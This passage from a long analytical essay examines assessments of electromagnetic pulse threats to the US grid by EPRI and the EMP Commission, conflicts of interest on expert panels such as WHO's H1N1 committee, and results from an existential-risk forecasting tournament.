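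The study estimated that about 5 percent of the places where transmission lines end could have a damaged or disrupted relay at the lower strength, and about 15 percent at the higher one. For the slow pulse, it found that a regional blackout was possible and widespread loss of large transformers was unlikely. EPRI's earlier *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment* estimated that a voltage collapse could cover several states or more, but no scenario it examined brought down the whole national grid.

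Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* reports EPRI's best-known conclusion, that its research did not support the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. The article also reports two qualifications. EPRI found that the fast pulse would not immediately black out a whole interconnection, one of the country's three main linked grids, but said this finding was not conclusive because nobody knew how damaged relays would behave. EPRI also expected recovery to take about as long as after past large blackouts only if utilities first installed protection against the fast pulse. The commission was describing a grid without that protection, so the two forecasts of how long a blackout would last contradict each other less directly than the headlines suggested.

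### Why the weaker field threatened more transformers

In February 2022, EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* repeated the institute's earlier transformer study with the same 11 targets and the Energy Department's new field strengths. The department had not specified how the field varies from place to place, so the engineers took that pattern from the commission. For each of tens of thousands of transformers, they calculated the current and then the temperature of the hottest part, and counted the transformer as at risk if that temperature passed a limit. The limit for structural parts was 200°C for a transformer in good condition and 160°C for one in poor condition.

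Several of their assumptions probably made the result too severe. They did not know the design of each transformer, so they ran every one through 89 thermal models and kept the highest temperature. They also assumed that the grid stayed up, although a voltage collapse would probably end the heating early.

| Heave field | Thermal models | Transformers at risk, worst of 11 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 35 V/km (2019 study) | 5 | 21 |
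| Los Alamos, 35 V/km | 89 | 49 |
| Los Alamos, 35 V/km, without one design | 88 | 21 |
| Energy Department and commission, 25 V/km | 89 | 1 |
| Energy Department and commission, 50 V/km | 89 | 8 |

The Los Alamos field has a lower peak than the commission's, but it put 49 transformers at risk, against 8 for the commission's. The commission's peak covers only about 1,000 square kilometres, an area some 35 km across, and the field weakens quickly outside it. The Los Alamos field is strong over a much larger area. Since a line adds up the field along its whole length, a moderate field along all of a line can produce more voltage than a strong field along a small part of it. For example, a 200 km line with 35 km in a field of 50 volts per kilometre and the rest in a field of 15 would have a total of about 4,200 volts, whereas a uniform field of 35 would produce 7,000.

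The Los Alamos field also changes direction during the event, while the commission's field keeps a fixed direction. A field drives current only through lines that run at least partly along it, so a changing field can affect lines that a fixed one would miss. EPRI concluded that the field's pattern can matter as much as its peak, or more. The dispute over 35, 50 and 85 volts per kilometre therefore matters less, since it was mainly about the peak.

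The count of 49 also depended heavily on a single transformer design. Without it, the worst case was 21, the same as in 2019. At the target with 49 at risk, the number fell to 3 if all the transformers were in good condition.

EPRI did not model the commission's field of 85 volts per kilometre, but its results allow a rough extrapolation. Doubling the field from 25 to 50 volts per kilometre raised the highest number of transformers at risk at any one target from 1 to 8, and the total across the 11 targets from 3 to 45. If the numbers kept growing at those rates, a field of 85 would put some 40 to 65 transformers at risk at the worst target. The counts are small, so this is only a guess, but it suggests dozens of transformers rather than the hundreds or thousands that a year-long national blackout would seem to require.

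Losing dozens of transformers might still be serious. The commission cited a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the grid, who had said that attacks on fewer than a dozen key substations could cause long and widespread blackouts. Saboteurs could choose those substations, whereas a pulse would damage whichever transformers happened to be in poor condition and in the wrong place. EPRI did not study how losing the transformers would affect the grid, so how long the power would be off remains partly in dispute.

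### What the critics replied

The most detailed reply came from the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government and industry specialists that the US Air Force's Air University helped bring together. Its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) praised the relay tests but accused EPRI of choosing optimistic assumptions throughout, and backed the commission's figures instead.

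One objection was that EPRI had put its bomb at the wrong height. The fast pulse is strongest when a bomb explodes about 75 km up, and the task force calculated that moving it to 200 km cuts the peak by about 65 percent. The objection is fair about the peak, but a lower burst reaches less of the country. The line of sight from 200 km up covers a circle of about 7.8 million square kilometres, nearly the area of the contiguous United States, compared with about 3 million from 75 km. An attacker with one ordinary bomb can't get both the strongest pulse and the widest coverage, as the scenarios of national collapse require. Bartlett's scenario, for example, had a burst 300 miles up, far above the height at which the pulse is strongest. EPRI's higher test level of 50 kilovolts per metre, which is also the international standard, partly compensates for the lower peak at 200 km.

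The task force put the best height for the heave at 150 km. The 2022 study largely answers this objection, because the commission's published pattern comes from its model of the Soviet test at 150 km.

A "super-EMP" bomb might avoid the trade-off. Graham told Congress that two Russian generals had described one with a pulse of 200 kilovolts per metre, four times the international standard. If such a bomb exists, its pulse could be strong across most of the country at once, and neither EPRI nor the commission tested whole systems against a pulse that strong. But the only evidence is the word of two officers from a rival power and similar figures in open literature, and the most advanced nuclear states would have such a bomb before anyone else.

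The task force also objected that EPRI had assumed a single bomb. Several bombs would cover the areas where one pulse is weak, and a later one could destroy the replacement relays. But the commission's own warnings were often about a single weapon, so a single burst is the right test of those warnings. Fewer attackers could use several bombs, and they would find it harder to stay anonymous. The commission had given anonymity as one reason deterrence might fail.

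The objection about the relays is stronger. In 2003, contractors for the commission found that protective relays began to malfunction, and some were damaged, at injected voltages of 3 to 5 kilovolts. EPRI's relays did not begin to fail until about 15 kilovolts. If the lower threshold is typical, many more than 5 or 15 percent of line ends would lose a relay. Outsiders can't tell whether the two groups tested different relays or tested them differently, largely because EPRI did not publish the makes and models it tested or how common each is on the American grid.

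Government tests give some support to each side. *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP* (Rooney, Bollen and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of three relay models for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. In radiated fields of 74 to 90 kilovolts per metre, well above the international standard, the worst result was a frozen display on one unit. But when the team injected surges at military-standard levels, all three unprotected models malfunctioned or broke. Control equipment for power plants failed at a tenth to a third of the current in that standard. The military levels are deliberately severe, so these results are closer to the worst case than to the typical one.

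The same team sent pulses strong enough to count as a fault into an intact relay, which did not respond to any that lasted less than about 4 thousandths of a second. The fast pulse is over far sooner, so it probably would not cause surviving relays to switch off healthy lines. That removes one way for a blackout to spread, although the team showed this for only one type of relay. Rooney and colleagues wrote that the vulnerability of the power grid as a whole "is unknown" because of a lack of test data, a more cautious verdict than the commission's or EPRI's.

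The task force was also sceptical of EPRI's estimate that a blackout would cost the eastern grid about 28,000 megawatts of demand. In 2003, a blackout that began when one line touched a tree led to the loss of more than 70,000. It seems odd that thousands of simultaneous relay failures would do less harm than one short circuit. The 2003 blackout also depended on bad luck, since computer problems had left operators unaware of what was happening. But a pulse could have the same effect, so the comparison suggests that EPRI's model underestimates how easily failures spread.

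EPRI had also studied only the transmission system, the high-voltage lines that carry power between regions, and not power stations or the distribution lines that serve streets and houses. Horton acknowledged this in the EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, saying "we don't want people to conclude that EPRI has solved the HEMP problem". A later EPRI paper reported preliminary research suggesting that the fast pulse could cause wide-scale damage to electronics and insulation in distribution systems. The industry's engineers have therefore come to agree in part with their critics on this point.

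George Baker, a senior adviser to the commission, called EPRI's conclusions "premature" because EPRI had not tested high-voltage transformers at realistic threat levels. The advocacy group Resilient Societies (2019) published his statement. In 2017 the commission had recommended that engineers test large transformers until they failed. EPRI's 2022 study added 84 thermal models instead. These improve on the earlier five but cannot replace tests to failure, and the results can depend heavily on one model, since a single design more than doubled the worst count.

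The tests therefore support predictions of a blackout across several states, with relay damage that would slow the recovery. They give little support to predictions that hundreds of large transformers would be lost, and without those losses it is hard to see why the whole country would lose power for a year. Damage to power stations and distribution lines could still lengthen the blackout, but nobody has measured by how much.

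Protecting the grid can be worth the price even if an attack would not kill 300 million people or cause a national blackout. The commission estimated in 2008 that protecting the grid's critical parts would cost about $2 billion, or $50 million a year over 40 years. If an attack would cause $100 billion of damage, a round figure for a regional disaster, and the protection would prevent all of it, the spending pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 2,000 a year. The cost estimate may be too low, and no protection is perfect, so the break-even chance could be higher. EPRI and the Pentagon's testers recommended fairly simple protection for relays, such as surge suppressors and better-shielded cables. In the Pentagon tests, such protection let two of the three relay models survive the full military surge and raised the third's damage threshold more than fivefold.

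### The 15-year forecast

The commission made one kind of forecast whose time frame has since passed. Congress asked it which hostile states or groups could acquire the means for an electromagnetic pulse attack within 15 years, and its 2004 report covered trends up to 2018. The commission named Russia and China as already having the capability, and said that "rogue states, such as North Korea and Iran, may also be developing" it.

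By late 2017, North Korea could reasonably be said to have the basic means for an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack. That year it tested a much more powerful bomb than its earlier ones, and its first intercontinental missiles. An EMP attack requires neither an accurate missile nor a warhead that can survive re-entry, because the bomb explodes above the atmosphere. In September, North Korea's state news agency said the new bomb could be detonated at high altitude for a "super-powerful EMP" attack. A month later, *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack* (Graham and Pry, 2017) called such an attack an existential threat. The public evidence does not show whether North Korea's bombs would produce a pulse strong enough to do what the commission feared.

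Iran did not develop the capability. In 2017 the commission listed Russia, China and North Korea as able to carry out an attack, but not Iran. No terrorist group had acquired a nuclear weapon by 2018 either, although the commission had worried that one might fire a short-range missile from a freighter. The forecast was more accurate than those of Lugar's experts, who had expected far more new nuclear states than there were. But "may be developing" is such a weak claim that it would have been true under almost any outcome, so the commission deserves credit for naming North Korea but for little else.

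The commission's judgement of Iran shows how an assessment of capabilities can lead to claims about intentions. In 2008 Graham told Congress that Iran had launched a ballistic missile from a vessel in the Caspian Sea and had exploded others at high altitude in tests. He said that the commission did not know Iran's intentions, but that he could explain some of these tests only as preparation for an EMP attack. A missile can also explode at high altitude because it failed or because the testers destroyed it. When the commission left Iran off its list nine years later, the country still had no nuclear weapon to put on such a missile.

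## Members, money and advocacy: what the records show

Graham's explanation of Iran's missile tests went well beyond the evidence, and critics of the EMP Commission attribute this to its members' interests, since most of them earned their living in the defence business. Other critics have made similar charges against the scientists who advised on influenza, the consultants who warned about the year-2000 bug and the astronomers who wanted telescopes. These interests are usually easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they changed a finding, because experts can be right or badly wrong whether or not they have money at stake.

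The ideal test would be to put the same question to two panels that differed only in their members' interests, but no government has done that. The records contain weaker evidence, such as the opinions members held before their appointment, disagreements between people with similar careers, and errors that anyone can check.

A panel can also lean towards alarm without bribery. Its sponsors may pick members who are already worried or may ask it only about the threat, and campaigners may exaggerate its findings after publication.

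### Why governments appoint commissions

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, sorted presidential commissions by purpose in *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004). Some are meant to win support for a policy the president already favours, and others to gather information or bring rival groups to an agreement. Jordan Tama found in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) that security commissions most often change policy when they follow a disaster or scandal and have a narrow task, and that much of their power comes from prominent members of both parties agreeing in public.

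The two scholars' findings suggest how accuracy could suffer, though neither tested it. A sponsor who wants support for a policy has little reason to appoint a panel that might find the danger small. If a report's influence depends on unanimity, members also have a reason to choose wording everyone can sign, as the nine WMD commissioners apparently did with "more likely than not". Publishing the members' separate estimates would have told readers more, but it would have made the commission look divided.

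The EMP Commission looks like the kind that wins support, although Congress, not a president, created it. Roscoe Bartlett, the congressman who later asked Graham about the novel, sponsored it. Militarist Monitor, a website critical of American hawks, repeats an account that Bartlett became interested in EMP in 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, when he and another congressman met members of the Russian parliament. In that account, one of the Russians threatened that their country could explode a missile high over the United States and shut down its power for six months.

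The EMP Commission's 2004 report apparently described the same conversation, treating it as a sign that Russia had considered such an attack. The threat may well have been made in earnest, but the commission was presenting Congress with the sponsor's own reason for worrying, not with something it had discovered.

### Members who were already worried

According to the biographies the commission published in its report, seven of its nine members worked for a nuclear weapons laboratory or had business in defence or security. Lowell Wood was on the staff of Lawrence Livermore, and Joan Woodard was deputy director of Sandia. Graham ran a national security research company. Gordon Soper was a vice-president of Defense Group, a Pentagon contractor, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, was a consultant to the same firm and to Northrop Grumman. Robert Hermann was a partner in an investment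 firm specialising in defence and aerospace. Henry Kluepfel was a vice-president of SAIC, a large government contractor. A form at the front of the report gives the commission's address as 1710 SAIC Drive. The other two, Earl Gjelde and Richard Lawson, were in the energy business.

Firms like these could expect contracts from a national programme to test and shield equipment. But almost everyone who understands the effects of nuclear weapons has worked for a laboratory or a contractor, so a panel without such people would have known little about the pulse. It is more revealing that none of the biographies mentions work on food supply, public health or disaster relief, since the commission's most serious claims were about people dying for lack of food, water and medicine.

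People with similar careers can also disagree about the pulse. Stephen Younger, a former senior fellow at Los Alamos and former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argued that a pulse might cause short-term problems but was unlikely to cause lasting devastation. Richard Garwin, a physicist who published one of the first theoretical papers on the pulse, thought it highly improbable that terrorists could build a weapon that produced one efficiently. Whoever chose the commissioners could have found a sceptic with much the same background as the rest. The report was unanimous, so either they chose no sceptic or the sceptic gave way.

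Some members' earlier views are on record. Graham had sat on two commissions under Donald Rumsfeld, one on the threat from ballistic missiles and one on the military use of space. By 2005, he was an adviser to the Center for Security Policy, a think tank that supported missile defence, as were two of the commission's backers in Congress. In 2004, Graham Allison, later a member of the WMD commission, called a nuclear attack on America "more likely than not", and the commission used the same phrase in its forecast four years later. The shared wording may be a coincidence, since Sokolski traced the forecast to a government estimate.

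Worried people sat on these panels. The records only suggest that calmer people would have reached a different answer. The WMD commission gives some reason to doubt this, because most of its members were not experts and had no published forecasts to defend.

### A question about threat but not likelihood

There is better evidence that a commission's mandate shaped its findings, because anyone can compare the two. Congress asked the EMP Commission to assess the possible threats from states and groups that had or "could acquire" nuclear weapons and missiles, the vulnerability of American systems, the country's ability to repair them, and the feasibility and cost of protecting them. Congress did not ask how likely an attack was, or whether spending the same money on another danger would save more lives, and the members did not address either question.

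The EMP Commission's mandate made it easy to leave out a probability, but the law did not forbid an estimate, and the members chose not to give one. The law also told the commission to recommend any steps it thought the country should take, and whether a step is worth taking depends on how likely the danger is. When Congress asked NASA for a plan to search for asteroids, the astronomers also estimated how often impacts happen, because it would have been hard to justify six telescopes without that estimate.

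Congress funded the commission through the Pentagon, and the money does not seem to have made its findings more alarming. According to Graham and Pry, the Pentagon withheld a significant part of the money throughout 2016 and ended the funding on 30 September 2017, while a bill in the House of Representatives would have replaced the commissioners. If the funders had been steering the findings, the commission's claims should have softened over this period, but those of 2017 were more severe than those of 2004.

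Graham and Pry described the commissioners as people who had spent 17 years "trying to advance national EMP preparedness". The commissioners had presumably learned more about the subject in that time, but people who have campaigned for a cause that long are unlikely to report that it matters less than they thought.

### Campaigning with the findings

The campaign began twelve days after the first report came out in July 2004, when Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *The Electromagnetic Pulse Commission Warns of an Old Threat* (Spencer, 2004). The commissioners had declined to estimate the likelihood of an attack, but Spencer wrote that such attacks were "far more likely" than during the Cold War. Most of the commission's recommendations were about protecting and restoring civilian networks, which it considered well within the country's means. Spencer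 argued instead that protecting all of them was unaffordable and that missile defence was the "surest way" to stop an attack.

Spencer also recommended protecting the most important parts of the grid, and missile defence is a reasonable response to a threat that arrives by missile. But his paper would have given readers a probability claim that the commission had never made.

The clearest distortion came from the commission's own staff. In March 2005 Peter Pry, testifying on the commission's behalf, told a Senate subcommittee that an article in an Iranian military journal showed that Iran saw a pulse attack as the key to defeating the United States. According to Militarist Monitor, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* looked up the article and found that it was about computer hacking and the disruption of communications, and mentioned neither electromagnetic pulse nor nuclear weapons.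 Its author had attributed the passage Pry relied on to the *Washington Post*. This weakens the claim that Iran intended such an attack, for which the public evidence was already thin, but does not affect the commission's physics.

Pry later became president of EMPACT America, an advocacy group that held a conference on the danger in Niagara, New York, in September 2009. One co-sponsor was a food company whose owner was so alarmed that he planned to drill gas and water wells to keep his factory running. Frank Gaffney, the head of the Center for Security Policy, repeated the claim that nine out of ten Americans would die, and said that Iran was working towards that. By then, advocates were using an assessment that gave no probability of attack to help make the case for starting a war. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, had said in May that he favoured destroying Iranian and North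 Korean missiles on their launch sites.

Physics Today's *Conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic-pulse catastrophe* (2016) described press coverage of the campaign. Graham, who then chaired the revived commission, wrote an article in *National Review* with Pry and Henry Cooper, a former director of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. They wrote that North Korea had shown it could kill most Americans with a pulse. The *New York Times* had used the phrase "electromagnetic pulse" that year only in transcripts of Republican debates. The *Washington Post* and Slate also covered the subject, but many readers would have seen either the warning or no coverage at all.

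In 2017 Graham and Pry asked for missile interceptors along the Gulf coast, defences in space, and new American weapons designed to produce a stronger pulse. The records support the charge of advocacy after publication. It is also hard to separate the commission from the campaign, because the chairman and the chief of staff led both.

### The electricity companies' interest

The electricity companies that pay for EPRI would gain from a smaller estimate of the danger, because a larger one could oblige them to buy protection. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), prepared key messages for the release of EPRI's main study in April 2019. In *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, EEI stressed that a pulse would not cause a nationwide failure and that preventing an attack was a job for the armed forces, not for "individual critical infrastructure providers".

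The association's summary left out EPRI's admission that its finding about the fast pulse was not conclusive, but kept the condition about installing protection first. Spencer had been similarly selective with the commission's report, in the opposite direction.

EPRI's own results are harder to explain by its funders' interests, because some of them, such as relay failures and possible damage to distribution lines, concerned equipment that the funders would have to protect or repair. EPRI's collaborators included Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three weapons laboratories that had given the commission technical support, so a link to the laboratories does not predict which side an analyst will take.

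EPRI did not publish which relays it tested, though its engineers may have had good reasons to keep the details private. A biased choice of equipment would matter most in the relay tests, and nobody outside EPRI can rule it out.

### Drug makers and the World Health Organization

The records on money are fullest for influenza. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, a BMJ editorial, quoted a JP Morgan estimate that drug companies made $7 billion to $10 billion from vaccines alone in the 2009 pandemic. The journal published it with *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, an investigation by the journalists Cohen and Carter (2010) into the experts who advised WHO.

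The journalists' best evidence is about guidelines that WHO issued in 2004. Fred Hayden, who wrote the annex on antiviral drugs, confirmed that Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. WHO advised governments that were considering such drugs to stockpile them in advance, and many did. The experts who wrote the other two annexes had also taken money from drug companies. All three said or implied that they had filled in WHO's declaration forms, but WHO published none of the declarations and refused to release them when the journalists asked.

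Michael Osterholm, an American epidemiologist, called it naive to think that three scientists could have controlled the recommendations, since 22 people had contributed. He has a point about the final text, but the person who drafts the section on a drug has more say over it than the other 21, so I would not give the headcount much weight in Hayden's case. Even so, the guidelines were about what to buy, which makes them poor evidence that money changed anyone's estimate of how likely or deadly a pandemic would be.

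Cohen and Carter came closer to that question with WHO's first pandemic plan, from 1999. Its authors, who had worked with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza, a group funded entirely by drug makers, warned that a virus like that of 1918 would bring "unparalleled tolls of illness and death". This is a claim about how severe such a pandemic would be if it happened, and most influenza experts would have accepted it with or without the funding.

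The most serious suspicion was about the pandemic declaration of 11 June 2009. WHO kept secret the names of the Emergency Committee members who advised its director-general, Margaret Chan. Cohen and Carter asked whether drug companies had supporters on the committee who pressed for the declaration, and wrote that it had triggered the vaccine contracts. Butler, in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, pointed out that many governments had ordered vaccine weeks earlier. The United States, for example, ordered $932 million worth of vaccine ingredients on 22 May. Cohen and Carter conceded that many orders came before the declaration.

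Butler concluded that the committee could not have influenced these orders "in any way", which goes too far. The committee first met on 25 April, four weeks before the American order, and advised Chan that day that the outbreak was an international emergency. The dates show that the declaration did not trigger those orders, but they leave open whether the committee's earlier advice influenced them.

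WHO published the names of its H1N1 emergency committee in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists 14 members and an adviser, six of whom declared an interest.

| Person | Declared interest |
|---|---|
| Nancy Cox, US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Drug makers' international federation supported her unit |
| Arnold Monto, University of Michigan | Consultancies for five drug companies, each worth under $10,000; a research grant from a vaccine maker |
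| Claude Thibeault, aviation doctor | Medical adviser to the airlines' international association |
| John Wood, British standards laboratory | Contract research for vaccine makers |
| Maria Zambon, British Health Protection Agency | Contract work for vaccine makers in her laboratory |
| Neil Ferguson, Imperial College London (adviser) | Consultancies for three drug companies until 2007, under $7,000 that year |

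WHO decided that none of these interests justified excluding anyone. Four of the five listed members had links to vaccine makers or their federation, though three of those links were through public laboratories that have to work with manufacturers. The fifth, Thibeault, advised airlines, which lose money when people are afraid to travel, so any resulting bias would have been towards playing down the pandemic.

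In WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the committee that reviewed WHO's conduct reported no evidence of attempted or actual commercial influence. It had interviewed WHO's staff, its advisers and the drug companies, and had full access to WHO's internal documents. Its finding is stronger evidence than Chan's own denial, in a letter quoted by Mara (2010) in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, because an official accused of bias would deny it in any case. The committee also found that WHO had delayed declaring a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, whereas a body working for vaccine makers would have hurried.

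The review was not fully independent. Cohen and Carter noted that 13 of its 29 members came from the same roster of experts as the Emergency Committee, and that one of them, John Mackenzie, had chaired that committee. Mackenzie and Anthony Evans, another Emergency Committee member, both left the review before it reported. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the review, had co-written the history of the 1976 affair and served on the American working group in 2009. The reviewers cited that group's planning scenario to show that many experts had expected a worse pandemic, so they were relying in part on Fineberg's earlier work. As a WHO panel, the review committee also had no power to make drug companies open their files.

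The critics also claimed more than they had shown. The BMJ's editors wrote that WHO's decisions were "far from" free of commercial influence, although the investigation they were describing had found undisclosed ties but no decision that those ties had changed. When a scientist accused Cohen and Carter of insinuating that the experts would otherwise have given different advice, they replied that this was his reading and not necessarily theirs. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), a resolution based on a report by the British MP Paul Flynn, was more careful on this point. It referred to "possible influence" and criticised WHO mainly for secrecy.

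Only one study directly tested whether experts with industry ties saw a greater danger. *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* (Mandeville, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013) compared the risk assessments that academics gave to British newspapers early in the pandemic with the official estimates, and searched for each academic's interests. Those with ties to drug companies were more likely to talk up the risks and to promote the drugs, according to *Swine flu pandemic health experts with pharma links*, an announcement by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine.

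That association has at least two possible explanations. Money may have made the academics more worried, or companies may have hired academics who were already worried. In either case, a panel of experts with industry ties would probably lean towards alarm. The researchers also acknowledged that journalists may have sought out divergent views to balance a story or make it more newsworthy.

WHO's reviewers attributed the alarm to public-health officials' belief in preventing disease and their preference for erring on the side of safety. They wrote that critics who suspected hidden payments had ignored the strength of this ethos. The reviewers offered this as a defence, but it also describes a bias that disclosure forms cannot reveal.

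An American case shows that the ethos can sway a drug approval even without advisers on a company's payroll. In 1999 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving the flu drug Relenza, because it worked no better than a placebo in patients who were also taking medicines such as paracetamol. The agency's managers approved it anyway. Michael Elashoff, the agency's statistician on the case, told Cohen and Carter that the managers wanted something on the market in case of a pandemic.

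### Repair sellers and telescope builders

The members of the Senate's year-2000 committee were all senators, but some of its data came from a company with a financial interest in the problem. The committee had few figures of its own on other countries and small firms, so it quoted Gartner, which sold advice about the problem.

A shortage of data explains the pessimism about Y2K at least as well as salesmanship does. The committee's errors about other countries did favor its informants' interests. But Yardeni, who did not sell repairs, gave the most alarming odds of all. Analysts also sharply cut their forecast of embedded-chip failures before 2000, which would be strange if they wanted to sell repairs, although most customers had already ordered by then, so the cut cost the sellers little.

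The astronomers on the 1992 Spaceguard panel wanted NASA to fund a search that astronomers like them would run. They overestimated both the number of large asteroids and the rate of impacts, and both errors strengthened the case for funding. But astronomers themselves, including Rabinowitz and Harris, published the corrections. The lower numbers also made the search goal achievable, so the corrections were not entirely against astronomers' interest.

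Weapons scientists had more to gain from an asteroid threat, since the Cold War had just ended. In January 1992 NASA held a separate workshop at Los Alamos on how to intercept an asteroid, and weapons designers made up much of the attendance. In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), the science communication scholar Felicity Mellor examined the contacts between astronomers and weapons scientists. She argued that the astronomers described the danger through stories in which technology saves the world, and that these stories drew them towards accepting weapons in space.

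She is persuasive about how the astronomers told the story but gives little evidence about their numbers. The astronomers' panel, which met the year before the Los Alamos workshop, estimated the impact rates, and those estimates later fell. People's interests can shape what they propose to do about a danger without changing their estimate of it, as Hayden's annex on antivirals also suggests.

### Rules on balance and disclosure

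To guard against biased selection, the US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the President or federal agencies to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The act covers groups such as the President's science advisers, but not a committee of senators or a WHO panel, and Congress can exempt the commissions it creates. The act does not define balance, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the requirement.

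This kind of balance concerns members' opinions rather than their employers, so it could have been useful to the EMP Commission. Adding Younger or Garwin would not have reduced its expertise, and the commission would then have had to persuade a sceptical member or publish a dissent.

Disclosure has not improved steadily. In 2004 the EMP Commission printed its members' business connections. In 2023, an investigation by the *Guardian* and *Responsible Statecraft*, republished by the *Taipei Times*, found that nine of the 12 members of the commission that advises Congress on nuclear strategy had financial ties to military contractors or worked for think tanks that took contractors' money. The commission's final report did not mention these conflicts. It had recommended buying more B-21 bombers, and its vice-chairman, former senator Jon Kyl, had registered as a lobbyist for the bomber's maker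 in 2017. The commission's executive director replied that the members had followed the ethics rules of both houses of Congress, but did not supply a copy of the rules when the reporters asked.

WHO's review committee proposed publishing each WHO adviser's interests at the time of appointment, followed by a probationary period during which the public could comment. It also asked for clear standards on when an interest should disqualify someone. The Council of Europe's assembly wanted to go further and exclude everyone with a conflict of interest from sensitive decisions. Karl Nicholson, who co-wrote the 2004 guidelines, objected that companies and people with ties to them hold some of the most relevant information. Barbara Mintzes, a Canadian researcher on drug promotion, suggested consulting such experts but keeping them off the committee that decides.

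These proposals deal with who sits on a panel and what members must disclose. None would have required the EMP Commission to estimate how likely an attack was, or stopped its staff from campaigning on that question.

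## What forecasting experiments show about experts and rare events

Rules on balance and disclosure affect who sits on a panel, but measuring how well its members forecast requires asking the same people many questions with set deadlines and scoring their answers. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, did this for years with questions about world politics and found a small group of volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, whose short-term predictions were unusually accurate. Their record covers questions that resolve within about two years, whereas the commissions considered risks over decades, so nobody knew whether the skill would carry over to rare catastrophes.

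### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The organisers set 172 questions, some due within three years and others as late as 2100. Participants forecast alone at first, then debated with teammates from their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. They had to write out their reasons, and they could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The organisers could not score forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so on the distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

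In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

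The outcome by 2100 will hardly settle the disagreement between the superforecasters, who put the probability of a catastrophe at 9%, and the experts, who put it at 20%. If none occurs, the likelihood ratio will be 0.91 divided by 0.80, or 1.14 to 1, in the superforecasters' favour. If one does occur, the ratio will be 2.2 to 1 in the experts' favour.

Months of debate changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them soon. As evidence, they noted that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. But somebody who expects the danger to come from much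 more powerful future systems would also make forecasts like these.

A follow-up study gives that second reading some support. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 25 percent and the others at about 0.1 percent. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they had barely changed their estimates. They also named events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even the most informative of these would be expected to close only one point of the 25-point gap. Over the next 1,000 years, though, the worried group gave a 40 percent chance of an AI disaster on the scale of extinction or the loss of half of humanity, and the sceptics gave 30 percent, so much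 of their disagreement was about timing.

The tournament's experts were not a representative sample of their professions. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which devotes much of its effort to catastrophic risks, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the announcement pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suggested that the specialists who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Richard Betts had said something similar about people who study terrorism. Participants who gave high odds for AI disasters also tended to give high odds for biological and nuclear ones, which suggests that their estimates reflected a general outlook as much as knowledge of any one danger.

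### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, green technology and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about the same as the participant at the 3rd percentile.

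Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts "no disaster" scores well until a disaster happens, so this result reflects the choice of questions as much as the forecasters' skill.

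The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests the medians may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue. A commission could get the same improvement over its typical member by collecting members' estimates separately and publishing the median. Large crowds also do well on ordinary questions. A study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

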